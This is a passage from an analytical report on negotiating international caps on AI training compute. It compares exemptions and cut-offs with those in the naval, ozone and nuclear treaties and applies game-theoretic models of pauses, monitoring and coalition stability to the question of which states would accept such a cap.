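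The conference also produced a less visible kind of exemption. Britain suggested limiting cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, which allowed it to keep a class it was then building. The delegates agreed with little debate, and navies soon treated 10,000 tons as the size to build. In negotiations over compute, a state could similarly ask for a threshold just above its own programme. South Korea's A.X K1 model took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a limit of 3 × 10^24 would accommodate it without the treaty mentioning South Korea or existing models. The limit would also give other developers a target to build up to.

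### Counting factories before they opened

The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to hold their production and consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels from July 1989 (UK Treaty Series, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They then had to cut both to 80 percent of those levels from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998.

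Article 2(6) made an exception for factories that had produced nothing in 1986. A country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 production if it met all of these conditions:

- The plant was under construction, or under contract, before 16 September 1987, the day the Protocol opened for signature.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country completed it by 31 December 1990.
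- The extra production did not push the country's annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The country also had to notify the Protocol's secretariat. Developing countries that qualified for separate, easier terms could not use the exception.

The later cuts were percentages of the 1986 figure, so the benefit lasted long after the plant opened. Suppose a country made 100 units in 1986 and then finished a factory that added 20. Its baseline rose to 120, so it could make 96 units after the first cut instead of 80, and 60 after the second instead of 50.

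Article 2(6) names no country, but the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported at the signing that the Soviet Union would be able to finish CFC plants it was building. The article's conditions fit the Soviet Union, whose government wrote its factories into a five-year plan with the force of law, and the plan then in effect ended in 1990. Soviet agreement was also valuable. The week before the signing, the United States had suggested a rule that could have let any country with at least 10 percent of world CFC production block the treaty from taking effect, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* listed the Soviet Union among those countries. The Soviet Union did not sign on the day, but it joined in November 1988.

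The conditions kept the exception small. The requirement for earlier legislation stopped governments from inventing projects in the last months of the talks, as Britain had done with its G3s. The limit per person excluded the heaviest users. Ogden (1988), in *The Montreal Protocol*, puts American consumption in 1986 at almost three pounds a head, about 1.3 kilograms, so the United States could not have used the clause to build another factory.

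A base year in the past also prevents a rush to produce more, though it doesn't prevent lying. Ogden warned that the Protocol had no penalty for false figures and that manufacturers had an incentive to exaggerate their 1986 production, because limits on supply could raise the price of whatever they were still allowed to sell. Governments might also misreport their compute, since smuggling has already put many chips outside the official records. A state would have reason to exaggerate its total if its allowance depended on it, or to hide some chips if inspectors were coming to count them.

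Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got a ten-year delay instead. The US State Department's *Cable State 319737* described the delay to American embassies as a way to encourage broad participation and allow time for substitutes to reach the market. These countries' baseline would be their average use in 1995–97, still eight years away. This would normally give countries a reason to use as much as possible in those years, but the Protocol capped the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person.

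The members later tightened the Protocol until industrialised countries had to stop producing CFCs almost entirely. A generous baseline was then worth very little, because limits were set as a percentage of the baseline and that percentage had fallen almost to zero. Supporters of a compute cap could similarly concede a high starting point in exchange for a schedule that makes it matter less each year. An investor state would presumably expect this, but it might still accept if its chips would be worn out by then anyway.

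### What the AI drafts would spare

The 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already exempts most of what investor states own, since it would let owners keep their chips under monitoring and continue running existing models.

The related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require each state to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The new agency could also demand that the state use fewer sites. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about as long, around four months, so a government with chips scattered across universities and ministries would probably need space in someone else's facility.

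Existing models would also stay near their present abilities. The draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training, so the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP per run would apply. A government that had paid for a national language model could keep using it and make modest updates. Two-thirds of the 15-member council could approve exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. An investor state that failed to get an exemption in the original negotiations would need ten votes to get one later.

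The exemption for chips applies only to members. Under the same draft, states outside the treaty may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. If members could enforce this rule, a government that had invested billions would have to join to keep its hardware. The exemption therefore gives invested states a reason to join, whereas a blanket exemption for everything built before the cut-off would also benefit states that stayed out.

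Under a training cap of this kind, chip owners could still rent to people who run existing models, so little capital would be stranded, meaning unable to earn what its owner expected. Abu Dhabi would therefore have much less reason to demand special terms than under a cap on the stock of chips. The developers of the largest models have more to lose, and would probably ask for permission to finish training runs under way at the cut-off, or for a higher limit on updates to existing models. Because most of the American money is private, companies would first make these requests to the US government, which would then take them into the negotiations.

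Exempt chips can still be used for forbidden training. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, the Blackwell chips on Abu Dhabi's platform, equivalent to about 9,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 30 hours. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do it in under three hours. Inspectors would have more time to catch a bigger run, since one a thousand times over the limit would take the larger site nearly four months.

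The naval treaty avoided this problem by destroying the ships. Each power had six months to make a condemned ship useless for war, by removing its guns and other essential equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. Scher and colleagues would leave the hardware in working order and monitor its use. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would take over some of the work once developed. Distinguishing training from inference can be hard, because some kinds of training involve running a model many times and learning from its answers. And if a state quit the treaty and expelled the inspectors, it could start a forbidden training run the same day. Sparing existing chips would therefore let invested states keep what they have built, but it would also make the cap easier to break.

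The choice of cut-off date would also matter more than it did for CFC plants. Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months. The ozone negotiations began in 1981 and produced limits in 1987, long enough to build several such sites in succession. The shortage of chips would limit construction for at least the first year or two, so a race to beat the deadline would mostly raise prices and move chips towards the governments willing to pay. Negotiators could discourage such a race by setting the cut-off at the day talks began. They could also count unfinished projects in proportion to their progress, as Hughes did with battleships, so that a project with little more than a plot of land and an announcement would earn little exemption.

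### The twelve states again

In the invented example with twelve states, the cap was worth 71 units in total, but the leading investor and the host investor both refused it. Suppose exemptions for existing facilities cut the avoided harm by a third, because some dangerous work continues. They also reduce the leader's lost returns from 100 to 60 and the host's from 35 to 12. The position effects stay the same.

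| | Avoided harm | Lost returns | Position effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading investor | 40 | 60 | +25 | +5 |
| Host investor | 14 | 12 | 0 | +2 |
| Each of ten non-investors | 10 | 2 | −3 | +5 |
| All twelve states | 154 | 92 | −5 | +57 |

Every state accepts. The total falls by 14 units, from 71 to 57, but 71 was never available without the investors' consent. The more useful comparison is with what the ten non-investors could achieve by themselves, which is probably close to nothing.

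Each of the ten non-investors gives up 5 units compared with the full cap, or 50 in total, to win over two investors that were short by only 29 between them. Paying the investors 29 directly would have cost less, if the ten could agree on how to raise the money.

Exemptions can also weaken a cap so much that the states receiving them no longer gain from it. The leader accepts here only because the weakened cap still prevents 40 units of harm to it. If the exemptions cut avoided harm by half instead of a third, the leader would avoid only 30 units, and its net gain would be −5 and the host's −1.5. Both would then refuse the cap, even with the exemptions the other ten had granted them.

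## Why might latecomers resist a cap that leading investors could accept?

The weakened cap in that example left each of the ten non-investors 5 units better off, partly because each lost only 3 units from having its rank fixed. A government that plans to build its own AI industry might put that loss much higher. If the loss were above 8 units, it would outweigh the remaining gain (10 − 2 = 8), and the government would refuse a cap that both investors had accepted.

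A limit on growth can have this effect even if every state gets the same rule. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a latecomer has 1. Without a cap, the leader doubles its stock every year, while the latecomer, starting from so little, quadruples its own and catches up in just under seven years. If an agreement instead lets each state increase its stock by 20 percent a year, the latecomer stays at a hundredth of the leader's compute for as long as the agreement lasts, and the difference between them grows from 99 units to about 613 after ten years.

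Other rules would suit the latecomer better than the percentage rule. If each state could add ten units a year, the leader would have 200 after a decade and the latecomer 101. A limit on the size of training runs would hold the leader at the limit and let the latecomer catch up. The leader would prefer the percentage rule because it could keep its rank without spending heavily.

How much the latecomer loses depends on what would have happened without a cap. Quadrupling every year is optimistic when chips are scarce and richer buyers can outbid it. A latecomer that expected to fall further behind would gain from the 20 percent rule, because the rule stops the leader from getting further ahead. Resistance is therefore likely to come mainly from governments that believe, rightly or wrongly, that they can catch up.

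### The 1967 cut-off

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known agreement of this kind. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by little more than two years. All other members must do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

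India had a nuclear programme in 1967 but no bomb. It took part in the negotiations but refused to sign, objecting that the treaty stopped new countries from getting weapons without limiting how many the five existing nuclear powers could build. India tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by disarming. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. All three have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it.

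About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so latecomers don't always refuse to let others stay ahead. Most had no plans for a bomb. The treaty also promised them help with civilian nuclear power and promised that the five nuclear-weapon states would negotiate towards disarmament. How well the five have kept that promise is still disputed. Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had.

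Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a compute treaty could attract most of the world's states and still fail to win over the few latecomers with serious plans to build frontier compute. India's experience might encourage them to stay out. After more than three decades of restrictions, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed in 2008 to sell India civilian equipment, even though it still had not joined the nuclear treaty.

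AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test, because training runs grow gradually and any size threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the problem by naming the United States and China as the first members of its council. India or France would probably see that as a new version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, with the date set by whoever was ahead when the drafting began.

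### A ban on new material only

When Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council about gatekeeping in AI, he used an argument that his country's diplomats have made for years about fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need.

In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that now has 65 members and decides by consensus, agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The terms are known as the Shannon mandate, after Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who worked them out. The ban was to treat all states alike, and other countries had to be able to verify it. Members could not agree on whether it should also cover existing stocks, so the mandate left delegations free to raise this during the talks. Apart from a few weeks in 1998, the talks have not taken place. In 2009 the members adopted a work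 programme that included the talks but did not carry it out.

Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would leave each country with whatever it had already made. Raza Bashir Tarar, one of its diplomats at the UN, evidently had India in mind when he said, according to Dawn, that this would lock Pakistan into a permanent strategic disadvantage and that nuclear cooperation would further widen the gap between the region's stockpiles.

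In 2025 Pakistan told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the main advocates of a ban on producing fissile material for weapons were the few states for which it would be a "cost-free endeavour". This is largely true. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani think tank, the United States complained at the Conference that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on such production. A ban would therefore commit the other four to ending production that they say they have already ended.

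Pakistan has described the size of existing stocks very differently in different statements. In its 2025 statement it referred to "thousands of tons", but in another to the same committee it referred to "several metric tonnes". The larger figure is much more accurate. The International Panel on Fissile Materials has estimated in recent years that the world has over 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it Russian or American, and over 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it civilian.

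Some states with no weapons to protect share part of the objection. In 2014 South Africa supported negotiations but doubted the value of a treaty restricting only future production, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*. Pakistan has also denied that it alone is causing the delay. Dawn reported that its ambassador, Zamir Akram, pointed out that the Conference also lacked consensus on its other subjects, such as nuclear disarmament.

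The talks were still stuck in 2026. The Conference on Disarmament's (2026) agenda for the year has no separate item on fissile material, and Pakistan now maintains that the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility". Pakistan also held the last presidency of the session and so led negotiations on the annual report, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reported that Pakistan's representative blamed the long impasse on disagreement among members rather than on the Conference's rules.

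Stalling lets Pakistan keep making fissile material when most of the leaders have stopped. A latecomer in compute would not gain this advantage by stalling, because the leaders are still buying chips.

The comparison is also weaker because plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while AI chips last only a few years. If a treaty stopped the production of AI chips, the leaders' advantage would disappear within a decade. It would last only if the treaty let them replace old chips, as the MIRI draft does. A latecomer might therefore do better to argue about who gets replacement chips than about existing stocks.

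### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

Three recent papers use simple models to work out when two AI rivals would restrain themselves. One country may be ahead in all three models, but being ahead has quite different consequences in each.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing means putting safety first, which slows a state down but doesn't take it out of the contest. If both states pause, each has the same chance of being first to superintelligence as if both had raced. The leader's chance is:

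**chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead / uncertainty))**

The lead combines computing power, research progress and national wealth. The uncertainty is about what it takes to build superintelligence. With a lead of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and the laggard has 12 percent. A mutual pause keeps those odds, so it closely resembles the deal latecomers complain about.

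By the model's formulas, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses. If the winner takes everything, the laggard's expected payoff from racing is 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where 0.15 is the risk of catastrophe if it wins and C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning is worth 1. Its expected payoff from pausing is 0.12, so it should pause only if C is above about 3.6.

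The leader already has most of what it wants. With the same numbers it should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if it expects the laggard to race. This table applies the formulas to two states that are exactly level and to a leader with an 88 percent chance:

| Stable outcome | Level rivals | Leader with an 88 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
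| Both race or both pause, depending on trust ("Trust") | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The table shows why racing is most tempting when rivals are nearly level. Level rivals may race even if they think losing control is eight times as bad as winning is good, because neither trusts the other to pause. With a clear leader, both sides race only if C is below 1.4. But level rivals who trusted each other could agree to pause at a C of 2 or 3, whereas a laggard with a 12 percent chance of winning would refuse. A lead therefore makes trust less important, but the laggard has to fear losing control more before it will agree to pause.

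The laggard is easier to persuade to pause if losing is less bad. For example, if the loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit, perhaps because the winner shares its technology, the laggard pauses once C is above 2.2 instead of 3.6.

These thresholds depend on the 15 percent risk and the assumption of a single, final choice. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states would keep revising their decisions, and that a state that lost the race might build superintelligence anyway.

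### A follower that needs time to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause could last after two rivals agree to it. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It gets 81 percent of its early progress from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the rest from its own research.

If the leader halts, the follower, which is six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up. It takes this long because diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to close the rest mostly through its own slower research. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even without diffusion, because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

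The catch-up time matters because it is how long the leader has to detect cheating by the follower and restart its own programme. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, the race resumes and that country gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because the expected result is then 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2, or roughly the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

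In the example, compute doubles every six months, and countries can keep buying chips during the pause. A follower that started cheating one year into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference in value between pausing and racing. The cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

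Gan varies the example in several ways:

| Version of the example | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower does more of its own research (0.27 of the leader's speed instead of 0.13) | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Follower does still more (0.42) | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute | 4.4 | Never |
| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 12.0 | 10.8 |
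| Leader would get 60 percent | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |

A gap in compute or capability makes cooperation last longer because it gives the leader more time to respond, but unequal stakes shorten it. If the leader would probably end a race with most of the control, the follower gains less from an agreement that preserves that division of control and is more tempted to advance in secret.

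The follower in the main example is probably weaker than China. Its own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China would have about 37 percent of the American research speed if both countries devoted the same share of their chips to research. Other things equal, cooperation would then end between month 2.5 and month 8.

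These dates are illustrative. Gan took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and monitoring cost himself. He also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the halted leader. But if the leader restarted on schedule after three years, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

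The effect of growing compute seems more robust than any particular date. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A cap on compute growth would slow the decline in catch-up time and so help a research pause last. But it would do this by keeping the follower short of chips, which gives a latecomer a good reason to object.

### A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning

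Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that would rely on a special processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove to other countries how the chip was being used or block forbidden uses. Their model asks whether two rivals would stay in such an agreement, using a short condition:

**value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1**

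The agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as neither side thinks it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning by breaking it.

Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to joining in the first place, and argue that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might sign. In their own worked example it would not, because the expected value of staying out is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than the value of 1 from signing. For the leader to sign, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17 percent, or the value of winning below about 1.39. Neither figure is extreme, but the result is sensitive to them. If winning is worth 2, the leader signs only if the risk is above 37.5 percent.

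Here the laggard wants an agreement more than the leader does. With a 20 percent chance of winning, the laggard values racing at only 0.27, so it gains 0.73 from the agreement. The leader would need another 0.08 to accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make up the difference, and on these numbers it could easily do so. They concede that losing to a rival is not really as bad as a catastrophe, so the laggard's gain is probably smaller than 0.73.

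Aarne and Petrie also expect lagging states to ask for caps. A lead in AI could grow by itself, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. A state that is behind may therefore want to use its military and economic power while it still has some to obtain what they call a balance of power guarantee. This could be a limit on training compute or on all compute in data centres, or a right to veto new training runs. Leading states would much rather keep developing AI and promise not to threaten anyone's security, for example by not building defences that make other countries' nuclear weapons useless.

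A cap on inputs might still disappoint latecomers. Aarne and Petrie note that even if both sides obeyed the same limit on training, the side with more compute could stay ahead by using it to run AI systems that search for better algorithms.

### Does inequality help?

The models seem to conflict. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wide gap makes the leader willing to pause and the laggard unwilling. In Aarne and Petrie's model, it makes the laggard willing and the leader unwilling. In Gan's model, a wide gap in capability helps because it gives the leader time to react, provided that the laggard still expects a fair share of control.

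Most of the conflict comes from what each model assumes about the agreement itself:

| | What the agreement does to the lead | Who is harder to persuade when the gap is wide |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader remains likely to win | The laggard |
| Gan | The gap stays fixed, and each side keeps its share of control | The follower, if its share is small |
| Aarne and Petrie | The two sides keep roughly their present balance of power | The leader |

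The leader in AI has reason to favor a cap that preserves its lead and oppose one that stops the lead from turning into wider dominance, while the laggard has the opposite incentives. So whether inequality helps states reach an agreement depends largely on the terms. The 20 percent growth rule is closest to the agreement in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and a low ceiling on training runs is closer to the one Aarne and Petrie describe. China might reject the growth rule and accept the ceiling, while the United States might do the reverse.

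None of the models includes a third state or treats public investment as a separate stake. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to achieve, but they have not worked this out. In all three models, the laggard is a serious competitor, unlike most latecomers.

If we nevertheless apply the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to a state with a 0.1 percent chance of winning, they imply that it should refuse to pause unless C is above about 4.2. Racing while the leader pauses would more than quadruple its chance, to about 0.45 percent. But it would gain less than 0.3 percent of the value of winning, so a small concession should persuade it to pause.

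Real latecomers could be much harder to satisfy than those in the three models, because governments such as India's and Nigeria's also want AI for their own industries and public services. A percentage cap on growth would delay that use of AI or make it more expensive, even if neither government had any interest in superintelligence, and none of the models includes either effect.

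## Do unequal stakes make a broad agreement easier or harder to reach?

When only two rivals negotiate, each knows that the agreement will fail if it refuses. With twelve states, or nearly 200, a government can hope that the others will limit themselves while it stays out. Economists have studied this problem in pollution treaties since the early 1990s. In most of their models, unequal stakes make a broad agreement harder to reach if states can't pay each other and easier if they can, but the result depends heavily on how the states differ.

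### When a coalition holds together

In this literature a coalition is the group of states that have joined an agreement. It is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If S is the current membership and V is what a state gets, the two conditions are:

**Internal stability: V(i, S) ≥ V(i, S without i), for every member i**

**External stability: V(j, S) ≥ V(j, S with j), for every outsider j**

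A member considering leaving assumes the others will stay together and adjust their limits to suit the smaller group. Nobody can force a sovereign state to stay, so the agreement has to be worth keeping for each member.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much treaties of this kind can achieve, and found that they can do little when many countries share the resource. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, or FAO, has published a worked example of his approach, in which ten identical states can each cut their pollution. Each state's payoff is:

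**payoff = 10 × everyone's cuts − 0.125 × (own cuts)²**

A state acting alone cuts 40 units, because each further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains in return. Coalition members also count the benefits to one another, so each member cuts 120 units in a coalition of three and 400 in a coalition of ten.

| Members | Cuts by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten states |
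|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The agreement is stable with three members. Each gets 4,600, the same as it would get by leaving, and by assumption an indifferent state joins. A fourth state would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it does not join. The three-member agreement achieves only about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

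Full cooperation fails here even though every state would gain greatly from it. If one of the ten members left, the other nine would still cut 360 units each, and the leaver would lose 7,200 in benefits but save 19,800 in costs. A large coalition can be stable under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* explains that when there are many states, this happens only if cooperation would achieve little anyway. Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation. Small groups are more promising, and the chapter cites the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success.

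A cap on compute for training runs depends on the United States and China, whereas no single state is essential in Barrett's ten-state example. If either country left, it would lose most of the cap's benefit, as would everyone else. The two would therefore have less to gain from free riding than Barrett's states do, though being essential lets them demand large concessions for joining. The other 190 or so states are in much the same position as Barrett's ten.

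### Unequal states that cannot pay each other

Economists long assumed that differences between states would make coalitions even smaller. A coalition that wants the highest total payoff asks for the largest cuts from the members that can make them at the lowest cost. Those members leave if they don't also benefit a lot.

Pavlova and de Zeeuw found a partial exception in 2013, in a model with two types of states that differed in both costs and benefits. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that large coalitions could be stable in this model, but only if they included states that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. Such states cut their emissions so little that the total hardly falls. The equivalent agreement on compute would have many signatories but barely reduce compute use.

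Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, let every state be different. Each state i has a share α of the world's total benefit and a cost parameter β, which measures how steeply its costs rise as it cuts more. In the 2015 working paper by Finus and McGinty, a member stays without payments if:

**2 × βᵢ × (sum of 1/β over the other members) ≥ (sum of α over the other members ÷ αᵢ)²**

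With m identical members, the left side is 2(m − 1) and the right side is (m − 1)², so the condition holds for up to three members, as Barrett found. If the states differ only in costs or only in benefits, the stable coalition usually shrinks to two. It also stays small if the states with the most to gain also have the fastest-rising costs. Li (2021) adds in *A comment on 'the anti-paradox of cooperation'* that in this last case the few members are always states with high benefits and high costs.

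Unequal stakes can support a broad agreement if the states that benefit most can also cut at the lowest cost. In an example from Finus and McGinty, two of ten states get 43 and 41 percent of the benefit, and the other eight get 2 percent each. The two states' costs rise over a thousand times more slowly than the others'. All ten stay in the agreement without any payments, and total cuts are 2.4 times what they would be with no agreement.

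By the paper's formulas, the two big states in this stable coalition of ten do more than 99 percent of the cutting, so the agreement is close to a two-state deal with eight other signatories. The coalition is also fragile, because the first state would want to leave if one percentage point of the benefit moved from it to the second, giving each 42 percent.

Applied to compute, the model's cost parameter measures how hard it is for a state to give up a given number of chips, rather than its total loss from a cap. The United States would lose far more from a cap than Barbados would, but it can give up a million chips much more easily, because Barbados doesn't have a million chips. The United States is therefore the low-cost state in the model. A cap would need no payments if the leading builders were also the states that feared frontier AI most. If the fear is mostly in countries with few chips,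 the model predicts a tiny coalition unless those countries can pay the builders.

### How payments change the result

A side payment is money, technology or access that a state gets in return for joining. If members can make side payments, each of them no longer has to do well out of the limits themselves. It is enough that the coalition as a whole earns what its members could get by leaving one at a time:

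**sum of V(i, S) ≥ sum of V(i, S without i), over all members i**

If a coalition's total payoff exceeds the sum of what its members would each get by leaving, it can give every member that amount and share out what remains. Colmer (2011) shows in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* that the formula for dividing the gains matters. Some well-known formulas, such as the Shapley value, reward members for what they add to the group. Such formulas can break up a coalition that would otherwise hold, because a member that adds little may still do very well outside.

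Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) argues that side payments among identical states cannot raise participation in an environmental agreement unless the states can commit themselves in advance, because any state asked to pay would rather be one of those that get paid. Payments can help when states are very unequal, because it is much clearer who should pay whom when some states would obviously never join for the environmental benefit alone.

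McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, extended Barrett's earlier model to every possible coalition of unequal nations and ran a simulation with 20 nations. Members could trade pollution permits, so a nation that could cut pollution cheaply earned money by cutting more and selling its spare permits. This made leaving the agreement less attractive, and McGinty concluded that more cooperation is possible among unequal nations than among identical ones.

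The effect of inequality on cooperation depends on how states differ. In Finus and McGinty's model, if all states benefit equally, the stable coalition has only three members however much their costs differ, even with the best possible payments. This is surprising because big differences in cost create the largest savings. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, similarly find that inequality affects cooperation only if states differ in environmental damage and can make side payments.

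Before signing an agreement, each state makes cuts until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that state. States with equal benefits all stop at the same cost per additional unit, so they save nothing by moving cuts from one to another. A worried state cuts further than an unworried one, so the unworried state still has cheaper cuts left. The worried state can pay for those instead of making more expensive cuts itself. Only members get this saving, which gives both states a reason to stay.

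Finus and McGinty show that a coalition of every state is stable with payments between members, whatever the costs, if no state has more than two-thirds of the benefit and the squares of all the shares add up to at least 0.5. For example, both conditions hold if the two most concerned states have 65 and 30 percent of the benefit, since 0.65² + 0.30² is about 0.51.

Real stakes are probably not unequal enough to meet this condition. If each state valued avoiding an AI catastrophe in proportion to its economy, the United States would have about a quarter of the total stake and China about a sixth, and the squares of all countries' shares would add up to only about 0.1. With those shares, no distribution of costs would make a worldwide coalition stable. One or two powerful governments would have to be far more worried than the rest before the model predicted that such a coalition could hold.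 That is possible, because beliefs about AI differ so much, but the worried governments would then be paying the unworried ones, which would reward complacency.

Other models also give less encouraging results for payments. Colmer made costs and benefits more unequal while keeping their averages fixed, and found that both participation and total welfare rose if members used the best sharing rule. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, also found that payments enlarged coalitions, but all the extra members were states that suffered little from pollution, and emissions barely fell. They allowed only two types of states and assumed that damage rises faster as pollution accumulates. We don't know enough about the damage from frontier AI to say which model fits it better.

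### A penalty for leaving

In a model by Grabisch and colleagues, countries join or leave a coalition one at a time, and a country that leaves may lose money or reputation as a penalty. Some countries are vulnerable to pollution, and the others don't suffer from it. Without a penalty, the only stable coalitions are pairs of vulnerable countries.

Their numerical example has four countries, of which only country 4 is invulnerable. It resembles an investor state that doesn't believe frontier AI is dangerous. These are some of the payoffs before any payments:

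| Coalition | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57 | 6.07 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 23.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 11.78 | 6.28 | 2.56 | 4.50 | 25.12 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 12.67 | 7.17 | 3.33 | 3.61 | 26.78 |
| All four | 13.41 | 7.91 | 3.41 | 3.08 | 27.81 |

Country 4 loses 1.42 by joining the other three. If a country would lose at least that much by leaving, nobody leaves any coalition and the group of four is stable. But the pairs are also stable, and the process usually stops at one of them. It reaches all four countries only if country 4 starts the coalition, which has a 19 percent chance. Grabisch and colleagues argue that countries that looked ahead would choose this path, because the three vulnerable countries do better on it. Under their rule for sharing the total, country 4 gets an average of 4.50, exactly what it had alone, so the other three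 in effect compensate it for the 1.42.

Grabisch and colleagues don't test payments without a penalty, but their effect can be calculated from the table. In the coalition of 1, 2 and 4, country 4 needs another 0.89 to stay. Countries 1 and 2 would each lose 0.57 by leaving, so together they could pay it up to 1.15. That coalition is stable with payments and captures about three-quarters of the possible gain, compared with a third for a pair. Payments alone would not keep all four countries in, because they could get 29.00 in total by leaving one at a time and the coalition earns only 27.81. A penalty of about 0.3 would close the gap, compared with the 1.42 needed without payments. Paying reluctant states and penalising departures therefore work much better together than separately.

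Penalties may be weak in practice, though. As Grabisch and colleagues mention, Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and any damage to their reputations was not enough to keep them in.

### What the ten non-investors would pay

In the invented example with twelve states, the full cap made the leading investor 15 units worse off and the host investor 14 worse off, while each of the ten non-investors gained 10. Without exemptions, the non-investors must pay at least 29 units in all, or 2.9 each, to win both investors over. That would leave the investors no better off than with no cap, so they might hold out for as much as exemptions would have given them. Matching that amount takes 36 units, or 3.6 from each non-investor.

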